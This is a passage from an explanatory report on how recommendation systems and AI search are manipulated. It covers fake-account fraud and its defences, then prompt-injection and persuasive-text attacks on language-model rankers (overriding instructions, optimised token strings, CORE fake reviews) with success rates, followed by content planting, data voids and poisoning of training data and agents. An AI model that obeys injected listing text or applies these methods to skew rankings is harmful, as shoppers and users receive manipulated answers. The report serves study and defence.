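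Most of the fake plays Deezer found were of music not made by AI. If AI tracks make up 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, they account for about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8% of streams that were fake. These figures cover only the fraud that Deezer detected. The company also sells its AI-music detector to others in the industry, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious.

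Smith's case shows that one person can run thousands of fake accounts on major platforms for years. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because he wanted royalties and got them whether or not the services recommended his songs. Music recommenders learn partly from plays, so a similar operation could in principle get a song recommended to real listeners. Neither the reports on Smith nor Deezer's figures show how often that happens.

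### Catching fakes and making them costly

The most obvious defence is to look for unusual accounts. Some detectors check each profile separately for signs such as too many extreme ratings. Others look for groups of accounts that have rated suspiciously similar sets of items, a pattern that is harder to hide when many accounts share one goal.

Detectors of both kinds can flag more real users than fake ones, because nearly all accounts are genuine. Suppose that 10,000 of a service's million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real users. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 49,500 genuine ones. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged accounts that are genuine, is about 85%. A platform can't ban every flagged account, though it could quietly give their ratings less weight.

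Platforms can also make accounts harder or more expensive to create. Lam and Riedl suggested that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, could make an attack much harder. Charging for accounts should add a further deterrent, but it did not stop Smith. WFAE reports that he enlisted people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under false names. He paid for the accounts with debit cards obtained under false pretences from a company that supplies cards for employees. A fee deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the account can earn, and a fee that high would also put off honest customers.

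Deezer reduces what the attacker can earn by excluding the fraudulent streams it detects when it divides money among artists, as it announced in January (Deezer, 2026). It also keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026, McKerrell reports in *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music* (2026). This protects other listeners even when Deezer misses the fake plays, but it also keeps honest musicians who use AI out of the recommendations.

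### Limiting what a fake can do

A recommender can also combine ratings in a way that gives fake ones less influence. In the example of Anna, three accounts supplied 60% of the weight behind a prediction, and would have done so even if the shop had a million other customers. Methods that rely on a few nearest neighbours always carry this risk. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) shows in theory and in experiments that two other classes of algorithm, called linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust. Roughly, fake ratings can influence a linear method only in proportion to their share of the data.

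The "influence limiter", which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, does not try to identify fake users at all. Instead, raters have to earn their influence by predicting well. Whenever someone's rating changes the prediction for Anna, the system records the change. If Anna later rates the item herself, the system checks whether that change had brought the prediction closer to her opinion or moved it further away. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item according to this rule:

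largest possible harm ≤ net help so far + *c*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts that the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it is willing to accept. No account can do more than *c*/*n* of net harm, so *n* fake accounts can do at most *c* between them. An attacker can rate honestly and then use the credit to promote a bad book, but the harm to Anna can exceed the benefit she has already had by at most the small starting allowance. The guarantee holds no matter how few raters are honest.

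In a simplified version, suppose the shop wants to prevent 100 fake accounts from adding more than one star of error in total to Anna's predictions. Every new account then starts with an allowance of 0.01 stars. The thriller's three fake fans, who earlier raised the prediction from 2.43 to 3.97, can now raise it only to 2.46. If Anna reads the book and gives it two stars, the fake fans have used up their allowance and can't affect her predictions again until they have been helpful.

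Honest newcomers start with the same 0.01 stars, so the system discards nearly all the information in their first ratings. If a newcomer uses the full allowance to move a prediction in the right direction, they earn another 0.01 and can move the next one by 0.02, then 0.04 and so on. After seven useful ratings, they can move a prediction by more than a whole star. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the shop would have to start everyone at 0.0001 stars, which would only double the number of useful ratings a newcomer needs, to 14. Resnick and Sami proved that, in general, the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*/*c*.

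They also proved in 2008 that no other method with the same guarantee can reduce this loss by more than a constant factor. Until someone has rated quite a few items, the system can't reliably tell an informed rater from one guessing at random, so it has to restrict both.

The limiter has practical weaknesses too. It gains information about a rater only when Anna later rates the same items, and many people rarely rate anything. Its guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might post ratings that do little harm at first but distort predictions made after more ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami left that problem open.

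The proof also means that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everything genuine users say. So a platform has to make accounts hard to create in bulk, however well it combines ratings.

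## Text in a document that changes how a language model ranks it

When a language model ranks product listings, a seller can move her product from last place to first by adding a few sentences to its listing, without running thousands of fake accounts. This is subversion when the text is hidden or false. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for such attacks. But most of them tested the ranking model alone, and some attacks work much less well when a search engine also has to retrieve the altered listing.

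### Why wording can sway the model

If a seller writes a command into a product description, a keyword-based retriever such as BM25 can't follow it and only counts the words in it.

A language model can obey it. Software joins the operator's instructions, the shopper's question and the listings into a single text, and the model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next word:

p(next word | instructions, question, listing 1, …, listing *n*, answer so far)

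Everything in the model's input can affect its prediction, including the seller's text. Labels such as "Listing 4" show the model where a listing starts, but they don't prevent it from treating a sentence inside the listing as an instruction from the operator. Researchers call such a sentence a prompt injection.

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that text in a document can change how a model ranks it. The model may fail to tell where the document ends and its own instructions begin, or it may follow the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training models to follow instructions may make them respond to instructions wherever they appear.

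A false or slanted description could influence even a model that never obeyed commands in a listing, because the model has to use the descriptions to compare the suitcases. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found this effect with plugins, add-on services that a chatbot chooses from when it needs, say, the latest news. Ordinary praise in a plugin's description did not change the chatbots' choices, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals did.

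### Ranking by comparison

Suppose a shopping assistant has ten suitcases to put in order. Its developer can have a language model compare them in three main ways:

- In pairwise ranking, the model reads two listings and picks the more relevant one. Ten suitcases form 45 pairs, so comparing all of them takes a lot of computation.
- In setwise ranking, it reads a small group, such as four listings, and picks the best. The software repeats this with other groups until it has an order.
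- In listwise ranking, it reads all ten and writes out the whole order.

The ranking method matters to an attacker because the model's answer takes a different form in each method. An instruction to answer "A" or "B" makes sense in a pairwise comparison, but may produce nonsense when the model is supposed to write a list.

### Three families of attack

Attacks on these rankers fall into three families, which require different amounts of access to the model.

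Optimised token strings require the most. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text. The attacker adds a row of placeholder tokens to a listing, and an algorithm swaps them one at a time to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log p("1. [target product]" | question, listings including the string)

The loss is 4.6 if the model has a 1% chance of starting its answer with the target product, and 0.7 if the chance is 50%. To find promising swaps, the algorithm calculates how different tokens at each position would change the loss. An attacker can do this only with a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available. The finished string may still work on other models. Early versions of the method produced gibberish, and newer versions are also designed to keep the text readable.

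An attacker can write overriding instructions without access to the model. A fixed passage tells the model to disregard its task or judge by a different standard, and the attacker can paste it into any listing.

The third family is persuasive text that another language model refines. That model drafts a passage, the attacker adds it to the product's listing and checks how the product ranks, and the model revises the passage based on the result. The attacker needs to see only the ranking system's answers, but must query that system many times or practise on a similar one.

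### The 2024 demonstrations

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) tested optimised strings on a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines. The shopper asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, for an affordable machine. At first, Llama-2 almost never recommended the $199 ColdBrew Master, but it became the top recommendation after the algorithm made 100 rounds of improvements to a string in its listing. One answer described it as relatively inexpensive, although the listing still gave the price and the catalogue included machines for $29 and $59.

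The string was unreliable at first. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the model 200 times with the ten machines in random order, and the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of the runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string made in the same way lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. A seller can't control the order in which a search system lists products, so this unreliability is a serious weakness. But when the researchers also shuffled the machines while building the strings, both strings became much more reliable.

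Pfrommer and colleagues collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 product categories, such as tablets, with eight brands in each, and tried to promote whichever product a model ranked lowest. A language model wrote several passages to add to that product's page. The software tried each one, kept those that worked best and had that same model write variations on them. The researchers gave a product 8 points if the ranking model's answer mentioned it first, 7 if second and so on, and 0 if the answer left it out.

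With GPT-4 Turbo, the promoted products gained 5.0 points on average, 83% of the maximum possible gain. They gained 6.0 points (96%) with Llama 3 70B and 3.4 points (58%) with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo result is surprising because the content of the pages normally had little effect on that model's rankings. It ranked products based largely on their names, presumably because it had learned about the brands in training. An instruction in a page can therefore change a model's ranking even when the rest of the page has little effect.

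Pfrommer and colleagues then put the pages they had altered for GPT-4 Turbo online and gave the links to a Perplexity search model. They could not see how Perplexity processed web pages, so they repeated the added text 15 times on each page to make sure the model read it. The products gained 2.9 points, just over half of what was possible.

Nestaas and colleagues attacked commercial services directly, mainly with overriding instructions. They created web pages for invented cameras, hid the instructions from shoppers in tiny white text and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search service, for a recommendation. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Copilot recommended it 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it, close to the 57.9% rate for the real cameras.

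In another test, Copilot recommended two competing, invented cameras every time until the attack was used to promote one of them. It then began leaving out the other, so it recommended the promoted camera 2.5 times as often. In some cases, the attack also raised the rate at which a chatbot chose the attacker's plugin from zero to over 90%.

This attack puts sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many of them used the attack. A seller gained by attacking no matter what the others did, but when all four attacked, the services recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks.

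Most of the searches in these tests named the researchers' own website, so Copilot did not have to find their pages among millions of others. The researchers told Microsoft about the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections. The figures therefore describe how Copilot handled such pages at the time, and may not apply to the current service.

### Overriding instructions at scale

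Qian and colleagues tested overriding instructions much more systematically. They used two standard collections of web search questions, in which people had graded passages by relevance. For each question, a language model first chose among two or four passages. The researchers then added an instruction to a passage the model had not chosen and repeated the test. The attack succeeded if the model chose that passage or, in listwise ranking, put it first. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, instruction and ranking method.

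They tried two instructions. One replaces the task, telling the model to stop judging relevance and look for the passage that carries a certain marker. The other keeps the task but changes the criteria, so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant whatever it contains. Changing the criteria is the more realistic threat because, unlike replacing the task, it doesn't require the attacker to know what form the model's answer takes. With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, changing the criteria succeeded more than 99% of the time with all three ranking methods.

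Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and added more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, three months before their study of the full search pipeline. For pairwise and setwise ranking, their success rates differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. They corrected an error in the original task-replacing instruction for listwise ranking after consulting Qian and colleagues, but left that combination out of their later comparisons. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, for one of the two collections, with the instruction at the end of the passage. Model names include the size in billions of weights, except for Flan-T5-XL, which has three billion, and GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published.

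| Model | New task, pairwise | New task, setwise | New criteria, pairwise | New criteria, setwise | New criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 73 | 3 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 87 | 8 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 95 | 71 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
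| Flan-T5-XL | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | no valid answers |

Larger models were usually more vulnerable, as Qian and colleagues had also found. One likely reason is that they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. But there were exceptions. When the instruction changed the criteria in pairwise ranking, the success rate fell from 92% for the Gemma model with 12 billion weights to 71% for the one with 27 billion. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the same instruction 75% of the time, and the next size up only 3%. A buyer therefore can't predict from size alone how vulnerable a particular model will be. The repeat experiment also didn't always match the original. For Qwen3-8B in that same setting, Qian and colleagues had measured 27%, but the table shows 8%.

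The attack's success also depends on where the instruction appears in the passage. With Qwen3-32B, moving an instruction that sets new ranking criteria from the end of the passage to the beginning cut its success rate in pairwise ranking from 95% to 58%. In setwise ranking, instructions at the end often did 10 to 20 points better. The attack also tended to work better in short documents. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because an instruction makes up a larger part of a short text and so gets more of the model's attention. If so, brief product listings would be easier to exploit than long articles.

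### The models that resisted

The two Flan-T5 models chose the altered passage only about 3% of the time on average in pairwise and setwise ranking. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input before writing its answer and interprets each word using the text on both sides of it. Most chatbots use a decoder alone, so they interpret each word using only the words before it. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder-decoder design makes Flan-T5 less likely to give undue weight to an instruction at the end. Flan-T5 was also trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which may have taught it to detect passages that don't fit.

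Being too weak to understand the attack can't fully explain why the Flan-T5 models resisted it. With no attack, the larger one scored 0.69 on nDCG@10, close to Gemma-3-12B's 0.72. But both Flan-T5 models are small, and neither could produce a valid list in listwise ranking, even without an attack. Yin and colleagues also tried only two fixed instructions on them, and a passage that another model had refined against Flan-T5 might work better.

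### Damage to the whole list

Yin and colleagues also measured the effect on the whole ranked list, because changing one comparison doesn't necessarily change the list much. BM25 found candidate passages for each question, and a language model reranked the best 100 by the setwise method. Averaged over 15 models, with each instruction at either the start or the end of a passage, nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29. The attacks had almost no effect on the two Flan-T5 models or on a small Gemma model that could hardly rank at all. For the other twelve, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23. BM25 alone scored 0.51, so under attack, users would have got better results without the language model.

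An ordinary seller could not do this much harm, because the researchers added the instruction to every irrelevant passage among the candidates. An attacker would have to know which passages were irrelevant and be able to edit them all, and Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Pushing a single irrelevant product to the top of a good list does far less damage. In the earlier example with three relevant products, it lowered the score from 1 to 0.73. The test is a better guide to what a spammer might do by publishing many altered pages on a subject.

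### CORE and the commercial models

The highest published rates for refined text come from CORE, the method whose product pages usually ranked first on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in Kong and colleagues' test of invented brands. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, describe how it works:

1. A language model receives the shopper's question, the ten listings and the ranking that the attacker wants. It drafts an argument for why that ranking would be sensible.
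2. The software adds the draft to the target's listing and asks the ranking model to order the ten products.
3. It measures how similar the resulting order is to the one the attacker wants. If the similarity is below 0.7, a language model revises the draft and the software tries again, up to a set number of times.

The argument can read like a shopper reasoning through the options, or like a customer review that makes the same comparison in the past tense, as though the writer had bought the product. The review is fake even if everything it states about the product is true, because nobody has bought it. CORE also has a version that uses optimised strings, with a small open model as a substitute for the commercial one.

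Jin and colleagues took 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories, collected ten search results for each product and tried to promote the last result. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. Without an attack, the models mostly kept the order they received, and the target never reached the top five. With the best-performing form of CORE, the target came first 80.3% of the time on average and made the top five 91.4% of the time. The optimised strings put the target first about a third of the time.

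The fake reviews are also harder to detect than the optimised strings. A common way to detect gibberish is to measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. The original listings had a perplexity of about 30. Adding the strings raised it to between 1,000 and 2,000, while adding fake reviews left it close to 30, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would catch only the strings.

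The commercial models received all ten listings directly, in a fixed order, so this was a frozen-context test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Some evidence suggests that the results do not carry over to every version of a model. In the home and kitchen category, CORE's reasoning text got Claude 4 to rank the target first 83.5% of the time. In Kong and colleagues' test, which used different products and text, a Claude model hardly ever ranked CORE's page first.

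The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. In Jin and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, Pfrommer and colleagues' method put home and kitchen products first 34% of the time, compared with 81% for CORE's reasoning text. But Jin and colleagues had used a small Llama model to prepare the text for the older method. When another group tuned both methods to the model under attack and gave it the listings directly, the older method did much better than CORE.

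### How many attacks survive a full search

That group was Yin and colleagues, in their May 2026 study of the three-stage pipeline. They objected mainly that earlier work relied on frozen-context tests, even though altering a document can itself determine whether the model ever sees it. They therefore ran their attacks through the full pipeline, and concluded that earlier tests had substantially overstated the danger.

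The generator receives only the reranker's top five products and recommends three, so without an attack it would recommend no product that the reranker originally ranked tenth. If an attacker adds an overriding instruction to 100 of these tenth-ranked listings, the retriever finds about 59, about 20 reach the generator, and it recommends about 15. With CORE's reasoning text, the most successful method, the retriever finds about 95, about 68 reach the generator, and it recommends about 54.

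The table gives each method's results as percentages, averaged over keyword-based and dense retrieval. For the first column of figures, the researchers skipped retrieval and reranking and gave the generator all ten listings, with the altered one last. For the second, they included the reranker but guaranteed that the altered listing would reach it. The other three columns show how the listings fared in the full pipeline.

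| Attack | Recommended, generator only | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Full pipeline: retrieved | Full pipeline: reached generator | Full pipeline: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding instruction | 11.0 | 43.5 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| CORE, reasoning | 30.5 | 49.5 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| CORE, fake review | 30.2 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 |
| Refined text (Pfrommer and colleagues) | 77.5 | 56.8 | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
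| Optimised string (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Two newer kinds of optimised string | 1.2–2.2 | 1.8–2.3 | 76.8 | 4.0–4.8 | 1.0–2.0 |

The objection fits some of these attacks better than others, and it fits overriding instructions well. When the reranker was certain to see the altered listing, the product was among the recommendations in 43.5% of cases, but this fell to 14.8% when the search had to find the listing first. The instruction is the same block of text in every listing and has nothing to do with suitcases, so it makes a suitcase listing a poorer match for a question about suitcases. About 41 of the 100 sellers would have dropped out of the search results altogether if they had added the instruction.

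The method of Pfrommer and colleagues also looks much stronger in a frozen-context test, where the generator receives the listings directly. It got 77.5% of products recommended in that test, but only 40.3% in the full pipeline. Retrieval filtered out about 12% of the altered listings, which accounts for part of the drop. Much of the rest came from the reranker, which often moved the product up from tenth place but not into the top five, so the generator never received it.

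CORE did better in the full pipeline than with the generator alone, so testing only the generator would have understated the danger of this attack. One reason is that its reasoning text repeats the shopper's question several times, so the listing matches the question more closely and is more likely to be retrieved. Another is that the order of the listings affects the reranker and the generator differently. In this study, the attack worked better on the reranker when the altered listing was near the end of the input, and better on the generator when it was near the beginning. If the reranker promotes a listing from tenth place to near the top, the listing therefore reaches the generator in a position where the attack is more likely to work.

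Optimised strings scored 2% or less at the end of the pipeline, but the pipeline explains little of that result. They scored only about 1–2% even when the generator received the listings directly, although the researchers had built them with full access to the same model. They also required the most computation of any attack. On one high-end graphics processor, a string took between 18 and 40 minutes per question, compared with just over a minute for refined text.

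Products that start closer to the cut-off are easier to promote. Yin and colleagues also attacked listings that the reranker had ranked sixth, just outside the generator's top five. CORE's reasoning text got 69.5% of them recommended, and the overriding instruction got 29% recommended.

The experiment's limits may have made these figures too high or too low. The researchers used one model with eight billion weights, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and generator, and tuned the attacks to it. They chose it partly because earlier work had shown it to be vulnerable. A real attacker who has to practise on a different model would probably do worse. But in the February study, Qwen3-8B followed the instruction to change the criteria in only 38% of listwise trials, while Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 97% or more. With one of those as the reranker, overriding instructions might get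 well over 15 products in 100 recommended, but no more than about 59, because the retriever would miss the rest.

All the products came from one Amazon dataset, and the system was given only their titles and bullet points, without star ratings, customer reviews or sales figures. A ranker that uses this missing information might leave a badly rated suitcase in tenth place however persuasive its description is. Shops may also screen listings before ranking them. Yin and colleagues trained a small guard model on examples of these attacks, and it caught nearly all of them.

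## Manipulation of live AI search and assistants

Outsiders can influence a live AI assistant by three routes: the web pages it retrieves while answering, the text its model was trained on, and the notes it keeps in memory about a user. A new web page can change answers within an hour for anyone who asks a relevant question. Text planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it and releases a model trained on it, often months later. A planted memory affects only one person's answers, but it can keep affecting them until that person deletes it.

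Most of the measurements concern retrieval. An outsider on the open web must first get the assistant to find the page, whereas researchers who attacked rerankers in the laboratory altered listings already in the system's catalogue.

### Which sites AI search cites

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai measured where AI search services get their sources. They asked ten services 120 questions in Chinese and English about products, technical facts, news and opinions. The services were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese services DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The answers cited 6,356 sites a total of 17,211 times.

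A few sites received many of these citations. Each service's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% of its citations (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu). The most-cited site was Reddit on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. On Wenxin it was Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, which received 20% of Wenxin's citations. An attacker therefore has to choose different sites for different services, but can find them by asking each service questions and counting the links to each site.

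Ordinary users could publish on about eight of a typical service's top ten sites. To test how easy this was, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and post up to 20 harmless articles from each account. On 15 platforms, both opening an account and posting were easy or moderately difficult. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay. Reddit was harder to post on because, although anyone with an email address can join, new users need a record of well-received posts before they can post freely, and moderators delete many posts.

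### An invented protocol, an opinion and a keyboard

Liu and colleagues then tested whether new posts would get into the answers. They invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, and attributed it to an institute that doesn't exist. After checking that the services had no information about it, they published articles on nine platforms that the services often cited, and queried all ten services daily for a week. If an invented name or figure appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from the articles.

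Eight of the ten services, all but DeepSeek and Qwen, cited the articles within the week. The same test did much worse when the researchers ran it with an opinion topic (whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years) and with an invented ergonomic keyboard.

| Topic | Services that cited a planted article | Answers citing one | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
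| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The two percentage columns count answers only from the day a service first cited a planted article on that topic, and exclude services that never did. Over the full week and all ten services, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. If the answers were spread evenly over the three topics, about 39% of those on the protocol cited a planted article, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion topic. Only four of the roughly 335 keyboard answers repeated a planted detail.

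The keyboard case is the closest to a seller's situation, and it suggests that competing articles give these services some protection. Many people have written about keyboards, so a planted article is only one of many sources on the subject. But the topics also differed in the kind of question asked, and Liu and colleagues do not attribute the gap between them to any single cause.

The services also differed in how often they repeated details from the articles they cited. Once Doubao began citing the protocol, 86% of its answers linked to a planted article and 66% repeated a planted detail. Perplexity linked to a planted article in 37% of its answers but never repeated a detail. ChatGPT linked to a planted article in 35% of its answers and repeated a detail in 10%. A link in a list of sources does less harm than a false figure in the answer itself, because many people never open the links.

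The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a skewer shop, a bookstore and a toy, and published three posts about each. Posts about nine of the ten subjects were cited at least once. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name. Of all 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% repeated a detail from the posts. DeepSeek cited none of the posts.

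In a longer test, the researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the protocol when the test ended four days later.

### Placement, volume and a $14 purchase

Where a post appears matters more than how many posts there are. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that AI services cited often, and the other on a site they cited rarely or never. The article on the often-cited site showed up first in all five cases. The most successful of the other sites showed up only after 20 posts. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts led to no citations within a week.

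Publishing more articles on a favoured site helps, but with diminishing returns. On Sohu, a Chinese web portal, one article brought 24 citations and 20 articles brought 128. Each article count was tested with a different invented product, so the products may account for some of the difference.

The researchers also bought this service from a GEO vendor. They posed as scientists who wanted to promote a publication, invented an imaging technique for it and paid $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details. The vendor's accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so they would not have looked new to the sites.

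This was one purchase, on a subject nobody else had written about, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate how often such purchases work. They do not claim that people can reliably manipulate whichever answer, ranking or recommendation they choose, or that the planted text changed anybody's opinion. They caution that a citation to a site where anyone can post does not show that the post is false or that somebody paid for it. They reported their findings to all ten services, and six, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account.

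None of these articles contained instructions for the model. Hidden instructions may now be less effective on live assistants than false facts. A website for search marketers hid an instruction on a page about a fictitious product and tested twelve assistants on it. One obeyed and three warned the user, according to Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*. Eleven of the assistants had only one run each, which is too few to rank them.

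### Data voids

A data void is a question on which people have written little, so anyone who writes about it can supply most of what a search finds. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, before AI search existed. Readers can often recognise a void on a traditional results page because they see one odd blog and several poor matches. An AI answer hides the void because a model can write as fluent a paragraph from one page as from fifty.

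In February 2026, as an experiment, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the ranking as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody had ever searched for it.

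Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take the title from him by publishing an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had written about his hoax by then. The BBC article said the story was false, but it gave search systems another page that connected his name with the title.

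Germain's success seems to conflict with the Fudan team's result, in which 40 posts on a WordPress site had no effect. One likely reason is that other people had already written about the travel destinations, whereas nobody else had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. His site may also have had a better standing with search engines.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He says he also found real companies using the same trick on questions about health and personal finance.

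AI assistants can also repeat a false story instead of a true one when there are few other sources. Ahrefs, which sells software to search marketers, invented a brand, published an official FAQ for it, and planted a conflicting story on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode repeated false details from Medium, such as the founder's name, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Another model never made anything up, but it never used the brand's official website either, so a cautious model can keep a small, honest firm out of its answers.

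A void is useful to an attacker only if people ask the question. Almost nobody asks about journalists and hot dogs. The valuable voids are questions that customers ask but few people have answered, such as the one about hot tubs for sciatica.

### Covert promotion on Reddit

Sellers can also add to pages that assistants already use. In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were posting covertly to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

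A moderator later gave 404 Media an example for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Somebody asked for advice about cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others had commented, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

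These reports are good evidence that the moderators had a spam problem, but weaker evidence that anyone successfully manipulated AI search, because they do not compare chatbots' answers before and after the posts. Hidden advertisements on Reddit can also reach people directly, so the posters may have been targeting human readers as well as chatbots. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them.

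*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) used a simulation to test whether such posts could work. It studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Outsiders can't predict the searches, but the agents kept retrieving the same Reddit threads, videos and Wikipedia pages for different questions on a topic. User-written pages made up 17–23% of what three open-source agents retrieved.

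The Cornell Tech researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added a short text to one, so nothing false appeared on the live web. In one case, a sentence of about a dozen words led the agent to include an invented restaurant in a report on the best Mexican food near Austin, with a link to a real Reddit thread.

The agents never mentioned the planted name unless the search had returned the altered page, so the overall success rate is a product:

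P(name in report) = P(search returns the page) × P(name in report | page returned)

The search returned the page in 57–76% of runs, and when it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the planted name. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives an overall rate of 22–39%. The attack still worked when the agent read whole Reddit threads in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the content. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

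The simulation did not include Reddit's moderation. On the real site, moderators could delete a planted comment, and a new account may not be able to post one. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial service, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods where real people could find them. However, they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-written pages, so planted text could reach those reports in the same way.

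### Training text and the Pravda network

Planting text in training data is a slower method. If a developer collects enough copies of a claim, the trained model may repeat it without searching the web. Deleting the original pages would not change that model.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, so the non-profit suggested that they were meant for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

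In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56 answers. NewsGuard saw this as evidence that the network had influenced Western AI. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, so it benefits if they worry about unreliable sources.

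Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% of answers referred to the network, often to point out that its claims were doubtful. These references came mostly when the question was about something so specific that reliable outlets had hardly covered it. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, and they saw little sign of successful grooming.

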